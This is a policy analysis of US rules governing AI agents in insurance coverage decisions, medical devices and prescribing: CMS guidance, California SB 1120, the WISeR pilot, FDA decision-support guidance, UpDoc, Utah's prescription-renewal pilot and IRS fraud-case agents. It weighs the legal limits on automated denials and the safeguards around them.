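Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare. If a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request on grounds of medical necessity, the federal regulation in FindLaw's *§ 42.422.566 Organization determinations* requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review the decision first. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted licence and enough expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria.

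The regulation doesn't mention AI, but in February 2024 CMS sent plans a set of answers explaining how its rules apply to algorithms. A plan may use software to assist with coverage decisions but remains responsible for making sure the software follows the rules, according to JD Supra's *CMS issues guidance on usage of AI*. An algorithm would break the rules if it based coverage on data about many patients and ignored the individual patient's history, doctor's advice and clinical notes, according to AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans*. For instance, a plan can't let AI refuse a hospital admission without considering the individual patient.

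WHCA's *CMS Releases FAQs Clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage Final Rule* notes that CMS also addresses algorithms that predict how long a patient will need care. Such a prediction can inform a decision but can't by itself justify ending the patient's care.

An agent may therefore gather the records, compare them with the criteria and draft the refusal, but it may not send the refusal until a clinician has reviewed it. The regulation doesn't define "reviewed", so a plan could argue that a glance at the agent's summary is enough. The duty to consider individual circumstances weakens that argument, because a summary can leave out circumstances that matter.

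### California's SB 1120, clause by clause

California goes further with its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect on January 1, 2025. The table covers the act's rules for health care service plans, following the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). A parallel part of the act covers other health insurers.

| Clause | What it requires | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|
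| (d) | Plan staff or contractors who approve a request must tell the provider; they need no clinical licence | Approval isn't reserved for clinicians |
| (e) | Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request on medical necessity | No refusals and no partial approvals |
| (g) | The plan may ask only for information it reasonably needs | No open-ended demands for records |
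| (h) | Decisions within five business days, or at most 72 hours in urgent cases; a refusal gives clinical reasons and, to the provider, a responsible professional's name and direct number | Every case needs a deadline, and every refusal a named person |
| (k)(1)(A)–(B) | The tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances, and not only a group dataset | A prediction from similar patients isn't enough |
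| (k)(1)(D) | The tool must not supplant a provider's decision-making | The agent can't replace the clinician's decision |
| (k)(1)(E)–(F), (K) | No unlawful discrimination, fair application, no direct or indirect harm to the patient | The plan must check results across groups of patients |
| (k)(1)(G)–(I) | Regulators can inspect the tool; written policies disclose its use; the plan reviews its performance periodically | The agent needs usable logs |
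| (k)(1)(J) | Patient data stay within their stated purpose | No reuse of medical files for marketing |
| (k)(2) | The tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on medical necessity | See below |

Clause (k) covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer that uses fixed rules instead of machine learning must still comply. The state can penalize each failure to comply.

Clause (k)(2) also requires the clinician to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's history where it applies and the individual circumstances. The federal rule calls for a review of the plan's decision, while California requires the clinician to make the determination. An insurer whose doctors sign the agent's refusals without opening the files would struggle to show that the doctors had made the determinations.

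The better reading of the rule is that it allows software to approve care. One sentence reserves "a determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, and approving care arguably involves such a determination. But that sentence refers back to clause (e), which restricts only refusals and modifications, and clause (d) lets unlicensed staff approve care. A cautious plan might still have its medical director adopt the approval criteria.

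In California's law, the word "delay" could apply to more AI agents than "deny". *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent 10 hours on the road to get one spinal injection after Medicare introduced a preapproval step. California law doesn't apply to Curry's case, but the case shows how a request for one more form can delay treatment without anyone denying it.

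### Other states and the federal government

Several states have passed similar laws, with differences in wording that matter for design:

- Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, also says that software may not deny, delay or modify care.
- Texas bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision even partly, but allows such systems for administrative support and fraud detection.
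- Arizona, since July 2026, has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgment.
- Nebraska, since January 2026, has prohibited an algorithm only from being the sole basis for a denial, delay or modification.

An agent that recommends denials to a doctor easily complies with Nebraska's rule. The same agent is riskier in Texas, where a recommendation that shapes the doctor's conclusion might count as "partly" making the decision. A national insurer will probably design its agent to meet the strictest wording.

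State laws leave large gaps. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and state insurance law generally doesn't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. California's SB 1120 applies to plans in Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, only if the state gets any federal approvals it needs.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State laws such as SB 1120 stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

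Even after a successful challenge to SB 1120's AI clause, an older clause might still prevent AI agents from denying care. Clause (e), which predates the AI amendment and doesn't mention software, provides that "no individual" other than a clinician may deny care. An insurer could argue that an agent isn't an individual, but it would have to persuade a court that the law allows software to make denials that it bars unlicensed employees from making.

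### An agent that can't say no

The case for treating refusals and approvals differently is that a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of needed treatment, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, and the insurer can protect its own finances. But a wrong approval can also expose a patient to the risks of unnecessary surgery, and a dishonest clinic that learns which phrases trigger automatic approval can use them repeatedly. An insurer that automates approvals therefore still needs to check a sample of them and look for unusual patterns among providers.

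Suppose a California health plan receives 10,000 requests a month for scans and physiotherapy. It builds an agent with tools to read each request and the patient's records, approve a request in full, ask the doctor for a missing document, and refer a case to a clinician. The agent has no tool for refusing or reducing a request.

Of 10,000 requests, the agent approves 7,000 within minutes. That share is plausible because Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts reported handling 88% of requests in real time in a pilot for hip and knee procedures, according to CMS. The agent asks for a document in another 1,000 cases and then approves 600 of them. Clinicians review the remaining 400, along with 2,000 cases that the agent never classified as clear enough to approve. At 15 minutes each, these 2,400 reviews take 600 hours, the work of about four full-time reviewers. Reviewing all 10,000 requests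 would take 2,500 hours.

Giving the agent no tool for refusing requests doesn't guarantee compliance. If a doctor asks for 12 physiotherapy sessions and the agent approves six, it has modified the request, so the approval tool should accept only the full amount. If the agent keeps asking for records until the doctor gives up, it has in effect refused. The plan can limit the agent to one request for records, which must name a document the criteria call for. It can also have ordinary software refer the case to a clinician after two business days, whatever the agent is doing. A crash should also lead to a referral, because it delays the request.

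If the agent refers a case with a note reading "criteria not met, recommend denial", the clinician starts from the agent's conclusion. To avoid this, the plan could first show the clinician the doctor's request and the records, and show the agent's comparison with the criteria only after the clinician has entered a provisional view.

The clinical rules also let AI agents issue some denials. An agent can deny a request because the patient's coverage ended last month, since that reason doesn't involve medical necessity. Insurers therefore have a reason to describe denials as administrative. "Insufficient documentation" is the hardest case, because deciding whether the documents are sufficient often means judging whether they show a medical need.

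### Disputes over denials

Three disputes from 2023 and 2024 concern decisions to deny care in which a clinician is formally responsible but software does much of the work. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, write that reported cases of AI-assisted blanket denials have increased, particularly in Medicare Advantage.

The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate, from records of earlier patients, how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company used the tool to override doctors and cut off nursing-home care. They claimed that more than 90% of its denials were reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2% of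 policyholders appealed.

The 90% figure, often called an error rate, covers only the people who appealed. At a 0.2% appeal rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which is little evidence about the other 9,980. The people who appealed may well have had the strongest cases. Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have a similar limitation. Plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024 and lost four in five appeals, but only one in ten refusals was appealed, according to an article linked in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

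UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need and said that physicians make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed two based on their contracts. The plan's documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A promise of human review can thus give patients a contract claim even where they can't sue under the regulation. The ruling did not decide whether UnitedHealth had broken its promise.

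Cigna's case involves much simpler software. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the company's PxDx system flagged claims in which a test didn't match the diagnosis, and that Cigna's doctors then signed denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna answered that PxDx isn't AI, that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests, and that it can't deny care because it reviews bills for care patients have already received. The last point is fair, but a patient can still be left with the bill. SB 1120 covers reviews after treatment as well as before, and nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed.

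The third dispute is about denial rates. In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. UnitedHealth said that the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored CMS criteria that call for closer scrutiny of such care. The increase doesn't show that software caused it, because the company could also have tightened its criteria or received weaker requests. To separate these explanations, investigators would need to compare similar patients before and after the company introduced each tool.

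### WISeR: paying firms to review Medicare claims

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation, which applied to less than 1% of spending on outpatient and similar services in 2023, according to Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A technology firm in each state reviews prior authorisation requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain.

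Like the Medicare Advantage rule, WISeR treats approvals and denials differently. The firm's software may approve a request, which CMS calls "affirming" it, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, or "non-affirmation". The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay.

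Doctors may skip prior authorisation, but the firm then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician reviews each of these claims, including those that turn out to be payable.

The payment terms, however, give the firm an incentive to refuse requests. CMS pays it a share, up to 20% according to Terzo, of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. For each qualifying refusal, CMS takes the average regional spending on that treatment, subtracts a discount for claims Medicare would have refused anyway, applies the firm's percentage and adjusts for quality.

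If the average spending is $1,000, the discount 3% and the firm's share 15%, the firm earns $145.50 before the quality adjustment for a refusal that isn't overturned, and nothing for an approval. In most of the insurance industry, requiring a clinician to handle refusals makes them more expensive to process than approvals. But under WISeR, the firm could pay a clinician $50 for a 20-minute review and still earn more than it would from an approval.

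CMS argues that other terms discourage wrongful refusals. A firm is paid only once per patient for a given treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and must cover the cost of every further review. It loses the payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can cut the pay of a firm that is inaccurate or slow.

These safeguards help, but the first two depend on somebody contesting the refusal. If a firm wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors overturn 35, the firm still collects about $9,500 for the other 65 unless an audit finds the mistakes. CMS could remove much of the incentive to refuse requests by paying a flat fee per correct decision, but the firm's pay would then no longer be tied directly to Medicare's savings.

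### WISeR's first year

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials after the programme's launch. It draws on about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing. Terzo reports that two firms refused 5,944 requests in three months and that one request waited 83 days for an answer. The refusal rate cannot be calculated without the total number of requests.

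CMS warned four of the six firms between January and March, according to a later batch of records described in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline to open its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

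Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed launch schedule and said the faults were technical and hadn't affected clinical review. Even if that is true, a clinician's decision doesn't help a patient who never receives it. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two.

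WISeR has reduced treatment. Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota used electronic health records from 2024 to June 2026 to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services than trends elsewhere would predict, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months.

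The pilot probably caused the drop, because a comparison group of services showed no statistically significant difference between the pilot states and elsewhere. Use of these services, which CMS had planned to include but never did, fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere (Levin-Scherz 2026, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*). Levin-Scherz also notes that the records weren't limited to Medicare patients, so the effect on the people WISeR covers may be larger than the reported figures.

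The study doesn't show whether the missing treatment was wasteful or necessary, and it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. A human-review rule protects patients only if their doctors submit requests, and some doctors may have stopped submitting them because of the paperwork. In that case, no clinician at the firm considered those patients.

WISeR's future depends partly on Congress. In May the Government Accountability Office found that the notice launching the model "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the firms, and that CMS should have sent the notice to Congress first. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the model, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate rejected a motion to take up a repeal, 46–50. The temporary law that funds WISeR expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to attach a ban.

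## Clinical AI: when software may act without a clinician

Several insurance rules let only clinicians refuse care, but US device law has no similar rule for diagnosis and treatment. Software may detect a disease or calculate a dose without a clinician's approval if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it for that use. Software that only advises a clinician often doesn't need FDA review, which gives developers a reason to keep a clinician in the workflow.

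The best-known autonomous device detects only one eye disease. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, according to a government spokesperson. Utah has agreed not to enforce some of its laws so that a company can test automated prescription renewals.

### The four criteria

US law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some kinds of software from that definition, including administrative tools for health facilities, as Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

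1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test device, or a pattern such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

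The third criterion rules out software that advises patients directly. It also rules out software meant to replace or direct a professional's judgment, according to FDA's guidance on the exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends explaining in plain language what data the software needs, how its maker developed and tested the algorithm, and what is missing from the patient's record. In one of its examples, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure is not a device. It identifies the guideline it follows and shows how the patient matches it. Another tool, which ranks depression treatments, is a device even though a doctor makes the final choice, because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient.

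An AI agent that finds the relevant guideline and quotes it could meet the fourth criterion fairly easily. An agent that answers from what its language model learned in training would find this harder, because there may be no way to tell which studies its answer is based on.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its recommendation. The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, which gets worse under time pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, even though a nurse or doctor must respond to it.

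The fourth criterion concerns what the software is designed to make possible, so software doesn't become a device just because a doctor stops reading the reasons for its suggestions and accepts them all. Under the GDPR, however, the same habit could make the doctor's decisions solely automated.

The guidance isn't binding, but the statute makes it illegal to sell a device without the authorisation it needs, and the government can ask a court to stop the sales or seize the product.

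### What the 2026 revision changed

The FDA issued the revised guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual for the agency to make such changes without seeking public comment.

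The most important change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA still says such software fails the third criterion, because a specific instruction directs the doctor's judgment. Without the change, a developer would have a reason to add a second, inferior option just to make a list.

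For example, software may now recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Software that also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection remains regulated. Software may also predict a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not the risk of an event in the next 24 hours.

Faruq and Deoras note that the FDA also moved its test for urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. This limits the new policy because the agency overlooks only a failure of the third criterion. An urgent recommendation therefore still needs review, even when there is only one sensible option.

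Software that benefits from the policy is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcement without a new law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. That seems right for AI agents, because the FDA gave software more freedom in what it may advise without expanding its freedom to act.

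### The incentive to advise

Suppose a company is designing an agent for patients with high blood pressure. Its regulatory position depends on which functions the company includes.

| What the agent does | Position under device law |
|---|---|
| Books a follow-up appointment | Administrative, so not a device |
| Lists drugs for the doctor, with the guideline and the patient's results | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
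| Recommends one drug for the doctor to confirm | A device, but no enforcement if it is the only appropriate option and the other criteria are met |
| Warns the doctor of a likely heart attack within 24 hours | Regulated device |
| Interprets continuous readings from a wearable sensor | Regulated device |
| Tells the patient to change the dose | Generally a regulated device |
| Changes the prescription itself | Generally a regulated device |

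An agent that lists drugs and one that changes prescriptions could use the same language model and be equally accurate. But a company can sell the first without submitting evidence to the FDA, while the second may need months of testing and review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by doing administrative work or following up on established guidelines.

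The distinction makes sense because a doctor who reads the evidence can catch a mistake and answers to a licensing board for the result. But this safeguard works only if the doctor has time to read the evidence. A doctor who gets 90 suggestions in an hour has 40 seconds for each, yet the agent can still fall outside device law if its maker designed it for unhurried use.

Whether an agent advises or acts alone also affects its scope. An advisory agent can cover hundreds of diseases without the FDA testing any of its advice, as long as each of its functions meets the criteria. An autonomous agent needs evidence for everything it does alone, so its maker has a strong reason to start with one disease and one decision.

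### How an autonomous eye test won authorisation

The first autonomous AI diagnostic system was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through its De Novo process for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness.

Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software analyses the photographs and advises either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. No doctor interprets the photographs before the clinic gets the result.

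Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none with a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at 10 primary-care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after brief training. An independent reading centre judged who had the disease, using more detailed images taken by professional photographers. The researchers had decided in advance that the software should detect at least 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those without it (specificity).

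The software achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% among the 819 patients the researchers could fully analyse. At those rates, a clinic that tested 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had the disease, could expect to detect 87 cases, miss 13 and refer about 84 people without the disease to a specialist. A missed patient might wait a year for another test. The software is still an improvement for someone who would otherwise have skipped the eye examination.

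The trial is a useful model for testing agents because it measured the whole process, including photographs taken by non-specialist staff. But the task was unusually easy to test because each patient had one correct answer and the software could recommend only two courses of action. An agent that manages a patient's diabetes for a year, by contrast, makes hundreds of decisions, and each can affect the next.

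### Changing a device after authorisation

A device maker normally needs new FDA clearance before making a significant change to a cleared device. This is a problem for AI developers, who may want to update their software every few weeks. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a change needs no new submission if it follows an authorised predetermined change control plan, which describes in advance what may change, how the maker will test each change and what results the tests must show. The FDA began accepting such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

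FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc shows how a clinician's plan can limit an agent-like product. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings by voice, text or a connected meter, and the software calculates their instructions within that plan.

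UpDoc's change plan lets the company add languages, insulin products and ways to enter data. The company can also add features for calculating doses around meals and raise the maximum dose a clinician may set. Every change must pass all the automated tests and preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Readings imported from another source must exactly match those entered by hand.

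The clinician approves a policy instead of each dose, so UpDoc can act on its own within limits it can't change. The FDA cleared the software under the 510(k) process by comparing it with an existing insulin system. It didn't require a clinical trial, and relied on software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative or agentic device?

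UpDoc announced its clearance on June 25, 2026. The company described the product as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models and part of an "agentic" platform, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But in September, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with a generative AI component.

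The agency's summary of UpDoc suggests how both statements could be defensible. It describes a conversation service, called the UpDoc Agent, and a separate clinical service, but doesn't mention a language model. Probably a language model talks to patients while fixed rules calculate the dose, so the FDA doesn't count the product as generative. If so, an agent has reached patients through an authorised device, but the FDA has not let a language model decide how much insulin someone takes.

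The separation doesn't remove every risk from the conversation. If the software records a spoken blood-sugar reading of 114 as 140, even a correct formula will calculate the dose from the wrong number. A designer can reduce that risk by having the patient confirm the figure on the screen.

Other generative products are close to the market. The FDA has given several of them breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with the agency and faster review but doesn't authorise a sale. They include tools that draft radiology reports, such as the one described in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that the agency also admitted generative products to TEMPO, a pilot that exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls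 with an AI voice agent. Under the pilot, patients can therefore receive treatment from a generative agent that the FDA has not authorised.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The agency would rate risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. It proposed no separate framework for agents but asked whether they need extra evaluation and oversight, Covington reports. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

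That trade makes some sense for a model with too many possible outputs to test. But patients would bear the extra risk in the meantime, and monitoring helps only if somebody can recognise a bad result and withdraw the product quickly. If another company supplies the model, the device maker may not know when it changes. The FDA therefore raised the possibility of using contract terms and technical controls to detect such updates. GSA's clause similarly requires vendors to report weakened guardrails.

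*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies filed hundreds of comments. Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). That argument is strongest when the fault is inside the model. It is weaker when a hospital causes the problem by ignoring the instructions or giving doctors no time to review the output.

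Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI don't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials waived the state requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A state can't waive federal law, so the pilot partly depends on the FDA continuing to hold back.

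The agent's scope is fairly narrow. It may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* says that a licensed provider must already have prescribed the drug and that each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot excludes high-risk medications. According to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026), the agent verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons not to take the drug, and refers uncertain cases to a clinician.

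Physicians review the agent's output for the first 250 patients. That is a small sample for 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Even if the physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Doctronic has a reason to follow the contract closely, because it could lose this protection if it doesn't. The agreement wouldn't by itself stop an injured patient from suing.

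Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians who checked its work accepted 91% of those recommendations. Of every 100 requests, then, the agent would have renewed six or seven that a physician wouldn't have. Some of these may be reasonable differences of opinion, and the figures don't show how many of the renewals would have harmed anyone.

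The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state's AI office has started an independent review, which should provide stronger evidence. A fair test would have outside doctors decide each request before seeing the agent's answer, and would compare how often they disagree with the agent to how often they disagree with each other.

The pilot was still in this first phase when Fierce Healthcare described the results. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said doctors were still in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work". The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when nobody checks the AI's work.

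In an April letter, Utah's Medical Licensing Board raised safety concerns about the state's AI prescription pilot. The board's physicians and other clinicians said the pilot had blindsided them, according to *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (Medical Economics, 2026). In July the board still wanted the state to halt the pilot, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

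One dispute concerns the agent's access to patient information. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's regular provider. The office weighed the advantages against how much information US clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair in that a busy doctor may renew a drug after a glance at the file, but a doctor with the file can look further when something seems wrong. A patient who feels well may not know that last month's blood test showed failing kidneys, and so can't tell the agent.

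The case for the pilot is that renewals are routine, while provider shortages and costs can leave patients without their medicine. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets because no appointment is available is also at risk. This argument is stronger for a stable patient on a common drug than for someone with depression, whose conversation with a clinician about a renewal may be the only chance to notice that they are getting worse.

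### Discrimination and health-record rules

A hospital has its own duties when it uses clinical AI, even if the FDA doesn't regulate the software. 45 CFR 92.210, part of a federal rule against discrimination in health care, prohibits hospitals, insurers and other organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools" on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) still included this section in July 2026.

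Since May 2025, these organisations must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The rule also covers tools that don't use AI, such as paper flowcharts for deciding which patients to treat first, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

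Under this governance requirement, an agent could schedule or refer patients alone. But if it uses age to predict who will benefit from a kidney specialist, the hospital has to identify that input and should check whether older patients are missing care they need. An organisation that breaks the rule can ultimately lose federal funds.

The hospital needs information from the developer to do this, and HHS expected much of it to come through another rule, the 2024 rule known as HTI-1. HHS runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records, which more than 96% of US hospitals use, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). HTI-1 requires developers of certified records to disclose how the predictive tools they supply were built, trained and tested. HHS intended hospitals to learn from these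 disclosures whether a tool uses race, sex or the other protected characteristics (DLA Piper, 2024).

HHS has since proposed to drop the disclosures, often called "model cards", along with related risk-management requirements. Its proposal, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The department argues that the cards have not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The cards may be too long and technical for doctors to use during an appointment, but a hospital's compliance staff could still use them to find a prohibited pattern.

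HTI-5 does not appear to be final, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advises developers to keep the existing disclosures for now. If HHS adopts the rule as proposed, hospitals will still have to identify risky inputs but will lose a standard way to learn about them. A hospital buying an agent now can protect itself by requiring the disclosures in its contract.

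## What agencies, banks and health organisations have deployed

In 2025 and 2026, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the FDA and the bank BNY described AI agents that mostly prepare work for an employee, who then makes the decision or approves the result. The agents assemble fraud cases, search regulatory files, correct payment details and draft replies to clients.

Human-oversight rules explain little about these limits. Only one limit clearly follows from a legal requirement, and it protects companies' trade secrets. Buyers more often cite security, the need to audit an agent's work, or doubts about a new tool. The FDA and BNY have both widened what their agents can reach, but neither has announced that agents may make the final decision.

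### Tax cases at the IRS

The IRS began with Agentforce, a commercial agent program from the software company Salesforce. In November 2025 it was rolling out the program in its Office of Chief Counsel, its Office of Appeals and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people in disputes with the IRS. The agents summarise cases and search for information, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive, said they may not make final decisions or pay out money.

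Tatum described these limits as guardrails added when the agents are built. It is unclear from this description whether the IRS asked for them or Salesforce offered them. It is also unclear whether the agents have no payment tool or are only instructed not to pay, which would be a much weaker safeguard.

Another IRS agent works closer to decisions about individual taxpayers. Machine-learning models already flag unusual tax returns, and the IRS compares those returns with other data for signs of identity theft or fraud. Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, reports that the IRS is piloting an agent for the next stage. The agent organises the correspondence, reads and summarises the pages a taxpayer sends back, builds a case and hands it to an employee for a decision. Jim Clifford, the official in charge of return integrity, said that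 a person would always make the judgments. He gave no deployment date or pilot results.

An agent that builds the case can still influence the judgment. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, describes a hypothetical taxpayer whose return is on hold. She sends in a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent's summary mentions only "address documents", and an employee with a queue to clear keeps the hold in place. Clifford's reported remarks don't make clear whether employees will see the original pages. If they decide from the summary alone, the agent's output is probably a principal basis for the decision, and M-25-21's seven practices would apply.

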